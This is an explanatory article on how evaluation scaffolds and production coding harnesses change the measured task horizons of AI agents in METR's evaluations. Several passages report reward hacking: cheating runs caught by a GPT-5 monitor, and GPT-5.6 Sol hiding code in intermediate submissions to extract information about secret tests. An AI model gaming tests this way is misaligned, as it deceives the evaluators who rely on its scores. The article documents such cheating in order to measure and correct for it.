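# How evaluation scaffolds and production harnesses affect the measured task horizon of AI agents

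## What a task horizon is and what a harness adds to a model

A task horizon measures an AI agent's ability in human working time. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert two hours. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They argued that scores on existing benchmarks are hard to translate into real-world ability, and that models improve too quickly for any one benchmark to compare early models with later ones.

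The agent in such a measurement consists of a model and a harness, the software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools, manages its context and decides when it stops. Evaluators run models in evaluation scaffolds, which are harnesses used for measurement. Customers mostly use the same models in production harnesses such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A published horizon therefore describes a model and a harness together, and the model may perform better or worse in a different harness than the published figure suggests.

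### From human times to a curve

To measure a task horizon, METR first times people on the tasks. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for only the successful attempts, so one success in an hour and another in four hours give a time of two hours. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks and used their own estimates instead.

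The original suite had 170 tasks. The shortest 66 were single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 came from HCAST, a METR collection of software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours, and seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. One nine-minute task was to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. One eight-hour task was to write custom graphics processor code to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

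The agent then attempts every task several times (about eight in the original paper, six in METR's current practice). A program scores each run, meaning one attempt from the instructions to the final submission, and the score becomes a plain success or failure. Where a task has a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance. Last comes the fit. Success falls as human time rises, and METR describes the fall with a logistic curve:

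p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b is a slope that sets how steeply success drops off as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve to the results gives h and b. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the same curve gives a p of 0.8.

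It helps to turn the formula round:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b(ln h − ln t)

The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of success to the probability of failure. The curve is a straight line when log-odds are plotted against the logarithm of human time.

For example, METR's original report gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as relayed on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and ln 4 is 1.386. On a log scale, the two horizons differ by ln 137 − ln 25, or 1.70. Dividing 1.386 by 1.70 gives a slope b of about 0.81. The curve then predicts 86% success on a 15-minute task and a little over 25% on an eight-hour one.

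A model with an even chance of success at its horizon may still succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its current estimates, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

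### What a better success rate does to the horizon

Most experiments on harnesses report success rates, so a rule for converting them into horizons is useful. Suppose a change of harness adds a fixed amount d to the log-odds of success. The right side of the equation becomes b(ln h − ln t) + d, which is the same as b((ln h + d/b) − ln t). The slope has not moved, and the new horizon is

h′ = h · exp(d/b)

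A gain of d in log-odds therefore multiplies the horizon by exp(d/b). With GPT-5's slope, a harness that raised success from 50% to 60% would add 0.405 to the log-odds and multiply the horizon by about 1.65, from 2 hours 17 minutes to roughly three and three-quarter hours. Raising success from 50% to 64% would double the horizon. The same gain in percentage points adds more log-odds when success is near 0% or 100%, so going from 50% to 55% multiplies the horizon by about 1.3, while going from 90% to 95% multiplies it by about 2.5.

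The same gain in success rate lengthens the horizon more when the success curve is flatter. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 1.0 and 0.77. With slopes in that range, raising success from 50% to 60% at a given task length multiplies the 50% horizon by 1.5 to 1.7.

The rule assumes that the harness gives the same gain in log-odds at every task length. There is good reason to doubt this, since a feature that keeps long sessions going when the model's context window fills up doesn't help with a five-minute task. If the harness helps mostly on long tasks, the average gain over a whole suite will understate its effect on the horizon of a strong agent, whose 50% point lies among those long tasks.

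It also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear in log time elsewhere. A small improvement can therefore move an agent's horizon across most of the flat range, much further than the rule with one fixed slope would predict. The straight line is a better approximation for current agents, which have horizons of many hours.

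### What a horizon does not measure

The hours in a task horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. The most common misreading is that an agent with a two-hour horizon works on its own for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would build up by trial and error.

A horizon also doesn't measure the total size of a job that can be split into independent pieces. METR gives the example of 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems, which amount to a one-hour task done 1,000 times because 1,000 people could do them in parallel. The same applies to searching ten million words for a few odd sentences. METR wants its tasks to be coherent, self-contained units of work that do not split so easily. Its example of a real multi-hour task is debugging a complex system,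 where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. By this definition, an agent that spends a weekend converting a thousand unconnected files may have completed only short tasks.

The human times that define a task horizon come from METR's contractors, who start each task with little context, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues from METR's own codebase, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Agents did about as well on those issues as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour horizon may therefore correspond to only about 7 to 24 minutes of work by someone who knows the project well. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks. Kwa and colleagues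 rated the tasks for "messiness" (whether the environment changes during the task, for instance) and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length.

### What a bare model lacks

One of METR's tasks, which takes people about 56 minutes, is to write a Python script that converts data from one layout to another. Whoever writes the script has to infer the conversion rules from example files.

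A bare model takes in text and returns text. Given only the instructions, it could write a plausible script, but it would have to guess the rules because it cannot open the example files. It also could not run the script to find and fix errors.

A harness supplies the missing parts by running the model in a loop. It sends the model the instructions and a description of the available tools, such as a command line and a file editor. The model replies with a request to list the folder and print the first example. The harness runs that command on an isolated machine, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then writes a script. The harness saves it, runs it and returns an error message, perhaps because some records have no date. The model patches the script and compares its output with the examples. The loop continues until the model submits its work, and the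 harness then ends the run.

The designer has decisions to make about every turn of this loop. If an example file is very large, the harness has to cut it, and where it cuts may determine whether the model sees the records without dates. If the conversation outgrows the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once, the harness must drop or summarise something. If a model tries to submit the first script that runs without an error, the harness can accept it or require a check against the examples first. Each run also has a token budget, the largest number of tokens (pieces of text the model reads or writes) it may use, and an agent that reaches this limit halfway through a repair usually fails.

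The ways agents fail suggest that such choices could matter a good deal. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and attributed half to giving up too early. They attributed 12 of 31 failed runs by an older GPT-4 model to repeating an action that had already failed. These are weaknesses of the models, but a reminder or a forced check in the harness might reduce them. A wrong idea about how to solve the problem is harder to correct through the harness.

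Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the capability it has, through prompts, tools, budget and harness. Before measuring a new model, METR tries it on a small development set of tasks, picks a scaffold that suits it and adjusts for what METR calls "spurious failures", which come from the setup and are weak evidence about the model's ability. METR then does about 1,000 runs in total on a larger test set. Keeping the two sets separate helps prevent METR from tuning the harness to the tasks that produce the score. Afterwards, METR checks whether the agent had enough tokens and whether any runs were reward hacks, in which the agent got its score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Poor elicitation makes the measured horizon too short, and readers can't detect this from the horizon alone.

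### Where measurement stands

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or longer, up from 14. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes in the revision, so the figure of 2 hours 17 minutes comes from the older suite. METR also changed its evaluation software, but attributed only a small share of the differences to that change. Kwa and colleagues had found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On the new suite, the doubling time for models released since 2023 was 131 days, a little over four months.

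The new suite soon became too easy to measure the strongest agents precisely. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Longer tasks had been added, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest. When an agent succeeds at nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate precisely where its success curve crosses 50%. Cotra (2026), writing from inside METR in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and did not take the number literally. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

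By September, METR was also judging models on a handful of hard tasks. Its pre-release assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 used five, including a constrained version of a popular contest to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026).

METR introduced the longer suite on 20 November 2026 in its latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on coverage in The Information, reports that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, and a harness that doubled an agent's horizon would match about 3.6 months of progress in models.

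The week-long figure is less reliable than GPT-5's two-hour figure because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. METR also added open-ended tasks, on which the agents did much worse. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review. In another, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did.

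## How evaluation scaffolds and production harnesses run a model

METR takes most of its horizon measurements with two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. It described how both work when it tested whether Codex and Claude Code would give longer horizons. All four harnesses send the model a prompt, run its tool calls and return the output. They differ in how many times they query the model before running anything, and in how much guidance they put in the prompt.

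### ReAct and Triframe

ReAct is about as simple as a harness can be. As in the data-conversion example, the model requests an action, the scaffold runs it and shows the model the result, and the cycle repeats. Nothing checks an action before it takes effect, so if the model overwrites a nearly working script with a worse one, it has to continue from the worse one. Modular, a scaffold METR used in earlier measurements, works almost the same way.

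Triframe makes several calls to the model for each action. First, an adviser, a separate model instance with its own prompt, suggests a strategy. Several actor instances then propose actions in parallel. Several rater instances, also running in parallel, compare the proposals, and the scaffold carries out only the one with the highest rating. Suppose the conversion script has just failed on records without dates. The adviser might suggest checking how the example files treat such records. One actor might propose searching the examples, and another might propose a patch that skips the records. If the search gets the highest rating, the scaffold runs only the search.

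The extra calls can stop a bad action before it does damage, which is useful when an action is hard to undo or when the model tends to repeat commands that have already failed. They help less when every proposal is based on the same wrong idea, and the raters may well miss the same errors as the actors. The calls also use more tokens. METR first built Triframe for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), and considers it suited to reasoning models in general. In METR's preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better with Triframe, but Claude Opus 4.5 did better with the simpler ReAct scaffold.

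### Codex and Claude Code

Codex is similar to ReAct, a simple loop that takes one action after another, but it has a more sophisticated tool for editing files. This tool matters because the alternatives are clumsy. To change three lines of a long script, a model with only a command line must either rewrite the whole file or write a substitution command that may change the wrong lines. A good editor lets the model change those lines directly, with fewer tokens and fewer mistakes.

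The main agent in Claude Code also runs in a simple loop, but it can start subagents at any point to search a codebase or plan the next steps. Triframe calls its adviser and raters before every action. Claude Code's subagents carry out pieces of work for the main agent rather than voting on its next action. On the data-conversion task, a subagent could read all the example files and report half a page of rules, keeping the raw records out of the main agent's conversation.

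Both products give the model much more elaborate instructions than ReAct or Triframe do, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tuned the products for their own models, whereas METR has not optimised its scaffolds for any one model family. METR found no significant difference in horizon when it ran its tasks in the products, although these are good reasons to expect longer horizons from them.

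METR tested versions of Claude Code and Codex that differed slightly from the ones developers use. It runs its evaluations in Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and took its versions of both agents from the inspect_swe package. It then added messages that tell the agent how many tokens it has left, and made the software re-send requests that timed out. METR describes the result as "still rough around the edges" and thinks that small changes, such as prompting the agent not to give up early, might improve performance moderately.

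### How METR runs an evaluation

METR chooses a scaffold using its small development set, and lists Claude Code, Codex, ReAct and Triframe among the candidates. A published horizon could therefore come from a production harness if that harness suited the model best.

Developers can help with this choice. OpenAI gave METR (2026) a guide on setting up the Codex harness for outside assessors for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. For the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this independently, and because the assurance covered only drastic improvements, OpenAI could have withheld a somewhat better harness without contradicting it.

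Once METR has finalized the setup, it launches six independent runs of every task in the test set, each with a token limit and a time limit. All the runs could in theory finish in about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair and people have to review the results.

METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 16 million, whether the model ran in METR's own scaffold or in the product. It gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million, the most it had used up to that point, partly because OpenAI's API for that model had no option to request several answers to a single prompt, which made METR's scaffold use more tokens per action.

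Suppose that each action adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation and the harness sends the whole conversation to the model every time. The nth action then uses n thousand tokens, so a run of n actions uses about 500n² tokens. A budget of 8 million tokens allows about 126 actions, and quadrupling the budget only doubles that number, to about 253.

Suppose a Triframe-like scaffold has one adviser, three actors and two raters, all of which read the full conversation. If the scaffold can request all three proposals in one call and both ratings in another, the model reads the conversation three times per action. If each proposal and rating needs a separate call, the model reads it six times, and the scaffold needs twice the token budget for the same number of actions. These numbers are only illustrative, since real scaffolds may shorten the conversation for some calls, but two harnesses with the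 same token budget can take different numbers of actions.

When the agent has nearly run out of tokens, METR's scaffold also reminds it to submit its solution. For some models the success rate jumps at that point, presumably because they had usable work they had not yet submitted. Without the reminder, an agent would fail those runs.

After the runs finish, METR looks for reward hacks, or cheating, such as using strategies that the task forbids. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide which ones to re-score. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a GPT-5 monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs. Reviewers judged 14 of them to be real cheating and marked them as failures, which shortened the estimated horizon by about an hour. The monitor had caught 95% of the known cases in earlier examples from other models, so it probably missed few.

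METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness, and the horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating. In some of them, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. METR believes that the prompts in a scaffold can influence how often a model cheats. A harness can therefore change a model's measured horizon without changing what the model is able to do, because reviewers reject more successes when the prompts lead the model to cheat more often.

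METR also re-scores runs in the agent's favour. When it tested Codex and Claude Code, it inspected tasks on which the product did much worse than METR's own scaffold, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained line breaks or spaces. Checking only poor results misses undeserved successes, which would have biased this comparison in the products' favour.

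METR was still using ReAct in June 2026, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. The token budgets for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are older and may not apply to the results Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026. Tasks that take a person a week could need far more tokens than tasks that take a few hours.

### Instructions, tools and safeguards

Longer instructions could extend an agent's horizon by adding working habits that the model doesn't reliably have. A to-do list keeps the remaining steps in view after hours of commands and error messages, but it can also keep an agent on a bad plan. In one METR run, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was not very good, and submitted it anyway. METR suggested that the model may avoid un-ticking items it has ticked off. This explanation is a guess about a single run, but it fits the general worry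 that instructions written for everyday coding may not suit a test in which only the final score counts.

Extra tools help when a task needs them. Some of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's failures came from tasks that assumed capabilities the agent's setup lacked, and a harness with the right tools could turn such failures into successes. But extra tools can also hurt, because the model has to read their descriptions and may pick the wrong one.

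The effect of internet access is harder to judge, because an agent that can look up the documentation for an unfamiliar library should complete more tasks but may also find a published solution and copy it. If a production harness adds a web search that METR's contractors did not have, the agent's success rate may rise while the human times stay the same, and the horizon then compares an agent with search to people without it. In daily work, access to a company's private documents and systems may matter more than access to the public web, but METR's self-contained tasks don't test that access.

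The production model may also have safeguards that evaluators leave out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model's safety as an agent in Claude Code and when operating a computer, which Anthropic ran without the additional safeguards it applies in production. The card also reports that Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin for its cybersecurity safeguards while it works to reduce false positives in its classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. These safeguards could therefore block a legitimate security task that the model would have completed in a test. METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, so production safeguards could also shorten a measured horizon. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one, apparently so that METR could assess the model without such restrictions.

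The system card shows that a laboratory may use its own product as a test harness. However, the tests it describes in Claude Code measure safety, including whether the model refuses malicious requests and resists instructions that attackers hide in its input. They do not measure a task horizon. For its outside evaluation of the same model, METR had ten business days of direct access through Anthropic's API.

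### Context, memory and subagents

A long run eventually produces more text than the model can take in at once. Compaction deals with this by replacing earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. It should lengthen the horizon of an agent that would otherwise run out of context, and it makes a token budget last longer.

In the earlier example, a simple loop with 8 million tokens could take about 126 actions. Suppose the harness instead compacts the conversation to 10,000 tokens whenever it reaches 60,000. The model then reads about 35,000 tokens per action on average, so the same budget allows roughly 230 actions. With 32 million tokens the difference is larger, at nearly 900 actions with compaction and about 253 without it.

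Compaction loses detail. If the summary of the data-conversion work omits that the agent already tried skipping the undated records, the agent may try it again. A poor summary would do the most harm in long debugging jobs, where each step depends on what the agent has already tried. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a simple scaffold with automatic compaction seemed to do worse than METR's main scaffold, but METR had also put much less work into the simple one.

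Compaction preserves information within one session, but many coding products can also load notes about a project at the start of a new session. These notes might record how to run the tests or which module should not be changed. They could help a great deal in real work. The maintainers of METR's codebase were much faster than its contractors, probably in part because they knew things that a person could write down. However, notes can also go out of date and mislead the agent.

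This kind of memory is of little use in a horizon measurement, because each run has to start fresh. An agent that carried notes from its first run into its second could begin with most of the answer, and the six runs would no longer be independent. If memory makes agents much more useful to regular customers, METR's method will not measure that benefit, whichever harness METR uses.

Subagents also save context, because the main agent receives a short report instead of the hundreds of files a subagent may have read. Several subagents can work at once, which helps a run finish within its time limit but doesn't reduce the number of tokens it uses. However, a subagent may misunderstand its assignment or omit an important exception from its report.

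Subagents help most with work that splits into independent pieces, such as checking 200 files for the same outdated function call. METR tries to keep such work out of its suite. A harness that divides up work very well could therefore help a customer a lot but make little difference to the measured horizon.

### Budget and stopping

A METR run has a fixed budget, and an agent fails if it has not finished when the budget runs out. A customer may also have a usage limit or be concerned about cost, but can often let the agent continue the next day. A larger budget helps only if the agent can make good use of it. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained only modestly after the first 5 million tokens of a run, so a larger budget alone would probably not have given that model a much longer horizon.

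The budget can also affect how the agent works before it runs out. An agent that knows how many tokens it has left can test its script again when it has plenty and submit when it is running low. METR therefore added token-usage messages to Claude Code and Codex. Because of a scoring problem, it ran one of the 69 groups of related HCAST tasks without these messages, but this is unlikely to have changed the overall result much.

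A run can end before the model has used its token budget, either because the model submits its work or because it reaches a limit the harness sets on the number of turns. The harness also needs a rule for replies in which the model requests no action. It can end the run or tell the model to continue. Ending the run penalises a model that pauses to describe its progress, while telling it to continue may leave a stuck model repeating the same steps until it runs out of tokens.

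Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that the way agents failed depended more on the harness than on the model. Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. With both models, failures in OpenHands-SDK tended to involve poor verification or the turn limit, failures in OpenCode tended to involve idle loops and running out of time, and failures in Goose were typically in reasoning. Turn and time limits are likely to matter most for horizons, since they rarely affect a five-minute task but may cut off an eight-hour one just before the agent finishes.

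### The missing user

Developers mostly use Codex and Claude Code interactively and check the agent's work as it goes, but nobody answers the agent during a METR run. GPT-5 in Codex often seemed to act as though someone would reply. It ended many runs with a short report and an offer of further help, such as committing its changes to git. This is sensible when a developer can respond, but in an automated test, an agent may fail the task if it offers to take a necessary step instead of taking it.

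METR thinks the lack of dialogue may also make the test conditions unlike those the model was trained for. If so, METR's tests of Codex would understate what GPT-5 can do with a person present, and the same might be true of other models trained to work with users.

Users also give the agent information. A user who looks at the converted data and writes "the undated records are missing" has found the bug for the agent. With enough help like this, an agent could complete much longer tasks than its measured horizon suggests, but the person would have done part of the work. Users can also make the work harder by giving vague instructions or changing their minds. METR designs its tasks to be well specified, although it has found some ambiguous ones, and nobody changes the instructions during a run.

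### Three kinds of retry

Descriptions of agent tests use the word "retry" for three different events, and they affect a horizon estimate differently.

The smallest kind of retry is re-sending a request to the model after it fails, for example because the connection timed out. The task, files and conversation are unchanged, so the agent gets no second chance at the problem, and a run with ten re-sent requests still counts as one run. Without this kind of retry, a network fault could end the run and add a failure unrelated to the model's ability. METR had minor trouble with time-outs in Codex and Claude Code even after it added re-sending, but did not expect a large effect on the horizons.

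If the machine running a task crashes, METR has to restart the run from the beginning. The estimate should count the completed replacement and not the broken run, so that the task still has six results. Sometimes METR has to repeat nearly all of its runs. During the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version under test and that METR should ideally repeat its evaluations. The main results in METR's report all date from after that warning.

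Restarting a run is fair as long as the decision to restart doesn't depend on the score. If an evaluator checks only failed runs for technical faults and restarts the faulty ones, the agent gets extra chances only on tasks it failed. The measured horizon is then too long, even if every fault was real.

A fresh attempt is a new run of a task after a valid run has ended. METR gives an agent six fresh attempts at each task and uses its success rate across all six. An agent that succeeds in three of them therefore gets 50% on that task, not full credit for succeeding at least once.

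A customer who throws away two bad scripts and keeps the third may remember the job as a success, where METR would record one success in three. The customer also needs some way to tell that the third script is the good one. If attempts were independent and each had a 50% chance of success, an agent would succeed at least once in six tries 98% of the time. Real attempts are not that independent, since GPT-5 failed every run on about a third of the tasks near its horizon.

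Repairs within a run are part of that run, not retries in any of these senses. An agent may run its script, read the error and change the code twenty times before it submits, all on one budget. Proposals that Triframe generates but does not carry out are also part of the run. When a user types "try again" in an open Claude Code session, the agent can still see its earlier work and now knows that the user has rejected it. That message is an intervention, and METR's runs contain nothing like it.

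## Horizons measured with Claude Code and Codex on METR's tasks

In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds, using one model from each product's developer, and found that neither product significantly increased the measured horizon. The result makes it unlikely that Codex would double GPT-5's horizon, but a 20% gain could easily have gone undetected.

### The four measurements

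METR had already measured horizons on its new task suite for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. One of its researchers then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the same suite, with the same token budget for each model as before. Any difference between a model's two horizons should therefore come from the harness or from chance.

Each product was compared with the METR scaffold that had performed better with the same model in preliminary measurements. This is the right comparison for finding out whether a published horizon would be longer in a product, but it is less helpful for working out which features of a harness matter. For example, Codex is a simple loop like ReAct. If it does worse than Triframe, the reason may be that GPT-5 benefits from Triframe's competing proposals, and Codex might still match or beat ReAct.

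The researcher also screened all the runs for cheating. Re-scoring correct answers that contained stray spaces or line breaks could only help Claude Code and Codex, but they still did not come out ahead.

### What 50.7% and 14.5% mean

Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. For each sample, METR redraws its results at random, so that some tasks appear more than once and others drop out, then refits the success curves and compares the two horizons. The percentages estimate how often Claude Code and Codex would have the longer horizon if the suite had contained a somewhat different mix of tasks.

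Two equally good harnesses would each win about half the samples, so 50.7% is very close to a tie. The percentage counts samples in which Claude Code did better, not tasks. It also doesn't show how large the difference between the harnesses might be, because tied measurements give a figure near 50% whether they are precise or very noisy.

With GPT-5, METR's Triframe scaffold did better in 85.5% of the samples, short of the usual threshold for statistical significance of about 97.5%. If the two harnesses were equally good, a difference at least this clear, in either direction, would still appear in about 29% of such comparisons.

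### How large a difference the test could have missed

These percentages can give a rough range for the ratio of the two horizons. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio is normally distributed across the bootstrap samples, with standard deviation s. A win rate of 14.5% then puts the mean 1.06s below zero, and a win rate of 50.7% puts it almost exactly at zero. The 95% range extends 1.96s to either side of the mean.

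The value of s depends on how uncertain each horizon is and on how closely the errors in the two horizons move together. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) described confidence intervals that often span a factor of two in both directions. That corresponds to a standard deviation of ln 2 / 1.96, or 0.354, for the logarithm of one horizon. If the errors in two such horizons have correlation r, then

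s = 0.354 × √(2(1 − r))

The correlation should be well above zero because both agents attempted the same tasks. A bootstrap sample that happens to contain many hard tasks shortens both horizons and leaves their ratio much the same. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max describes the uncertainty in different measurements as "highly correlated" for this reason. The formula gives these approximate 95% ranges:

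| Correlation r | Claude Code's horizon divided by ReAct's (Opus 4.5) | Codex's horizon divided by Triframe's (GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 to 2.7 | 0.22 to 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 to 2.0 | 0.34 to 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 to 1.6 | 0.51 to 1.2 |

The ranges are reconstructed from two percentages and a typical interval, and METR's own bootstrap samples would give better ones. Even the widest range for GPT-5 excludes a doubling of its horizon. If GPT-5's horizon in Triframe was 214 minutes, the revised estimate, the middle row implies a horizon in Codex of about 150 minutes, with a range from roughly 75 to nearly 300 minutes.

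The Opus 4.5 result is compatible with larger gains. The ranges in its column may also be too narrow, because a horizon is harder to measure for an agent that succeeds on most of the suite. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That estimate comes from the older suite, which had fewer long tasks. With an interval that wide, the range for Claude Code would extend to slightly more than double ReAct's horizon, even at a correlation of 0.8.

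The test also had a modest chance of detecting a real gain. With GPT-5's slope, a product that lengthened the horizon by half would raise success from 50% to 58% on tasks at the old horizon. With correlations between 0.5 and 0.8, a test like this one would find a significant difference for that gain only about 21% to 44% of the time. It would detect a doubling 50% to 87% of the time.

In March 2026, after the comparison, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. The mistake probably affected both harnesses similarly, so it is more likely to have changed the measured horizons than the ranking of the harnesses.

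### Failures in the products

The transcripts suggest some reasons why the products did not do better. These include GPT-5's habit of offering further help to a user who was not there, and the run in which Opus 4.5 stuck to a poor plan. METR also described Opus 4.5 wasting queries on a task that limits how many times the agent can query a function. In several Claude Code runs, it wrote a script that used up most of the queries without printing the results.

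In ordinary programming, a developer can easily fix this mistake by adding a print statement and running the script again. A habit of automating everything at once may therefore suit most Claude Code users but work badly on a task with a strict limit.

METR gave these failures as examples and did not count how often they occurred in each harness. Opus 4.5 might waste its queries just as often in ReAct, in which case the failure comes from the model and doesn't help explain the result. The GPT-5 example is easier to connect to the harness, because Codex is built for conversation, but many of GPT-5's closing offers may have come after it had finished the task.

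The researcher thought small changes to METR's rough versions of the products could bring a moderate improvement, and the comparison could have missed an improvement of about that size. The rough versions could therefore have hidden a real advantage of the products. Too small a token budget is a less likely explanation, since rerunning Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with four times as many tokens barely changed the horizon.

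A more serious limitation is that METR tested Codex with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI's version of the model specialised for coding. METR chose GPT-5 to compare Codex with Triframe more directly, but the researcher thought it plausible that GPT-5-Codex would be much better at using Codex. The researcher doubted that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the horizon, which still leaves room for a large gain.

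### Earlier checks and later models

In earlier experiments with Claude Code and Codex, METR saw no major improvement over its own scaffolds. It first ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 in Claude Code in April 2025, later tried Claude Opus 4 there, and tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex for its report on that model.

METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of under an hour in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's main scaffold. The lower bound of the confidence interval for the main scaffold was 75 minutes, still above the Codex estimate. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for workflows slightly different from those METR's tasks require. For infrastructure reasons, METR could not use exactly the same tasks in both harnesses, so the ratio of nearly three to one is unreliable, although METR expected the two results to be reasonably comparable.

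Including the February comparison, five models from two companies have shown no clear gain. If production harnesses usually doubled the horizon on METR's tasks, five results like these would be surprising. However, the five tests are not fully independent, because METR ran all of them on related sets of tasks, and a weakness in how it adapts outside products could have affected every one.

METR concluded that the difference probably isn't huge for other recent models either, and said it expected to keep checking as new models came out. It has since added Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and an early Claude Mythos Preview, among others, to its page of current estimates, but the page doesn't include results from a second harness for them. Those results would be useful because the newer agents can complete much longer tasks. Compaction and subagents could help an agent that can keep going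 through a week's worth of human work far more than one that fails after two hours' worth, where they do little.

*ShellBench* (2026), a more recent benchmark from outside METR, ran eleven models on much shorter, everyday tasks in several harnesses, including Claude Code, and found that the choice of harness had a small overall effect on the pass rate. This extends METR's result to newer models. But the median run took less than three minutes even in the slowest harness, so the benchmark can't show whether a harness helps an agent keep track of its work over a long task.

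### Whether a published horizon is a lower bound

People who expect models to do better in Claude Code or Codex often treat METR's horizons as lower bounds. No evaluator can try every combination of prompt, tools and harness, and an untried one might work better. On this view, a model's true horizon is the longest that any harness could produce, and every measurement falls short of it by an unknown amount.

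This definition seems sound, but a measured horizon can still be too long. It contains random error, and it may include successes that reviewers would have rejected had they noticed cheating. Trying more harnesses can add to the error. If METR ran its full suite in four equally good harnesses and published the longest horizon, luck alone would make that figure about 18% too long on average, assuming single-horizon errors as large as those behind the table and a correlation of 0.8 between them. METR avoids most of this problem by choosing the scaffold on a separate set of development tasks.

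The February comparison also makes it less likely that the published horizons are far below the true values. Claude Code and Codex were the obvious candidates for a better harness, and METR found no sign that either would have raised its estimates by much. A custom harness built for autonomous work might still do better than all four harnesses, since Anthropic and OpenAI develop their products mainly for people who check in on the agent.

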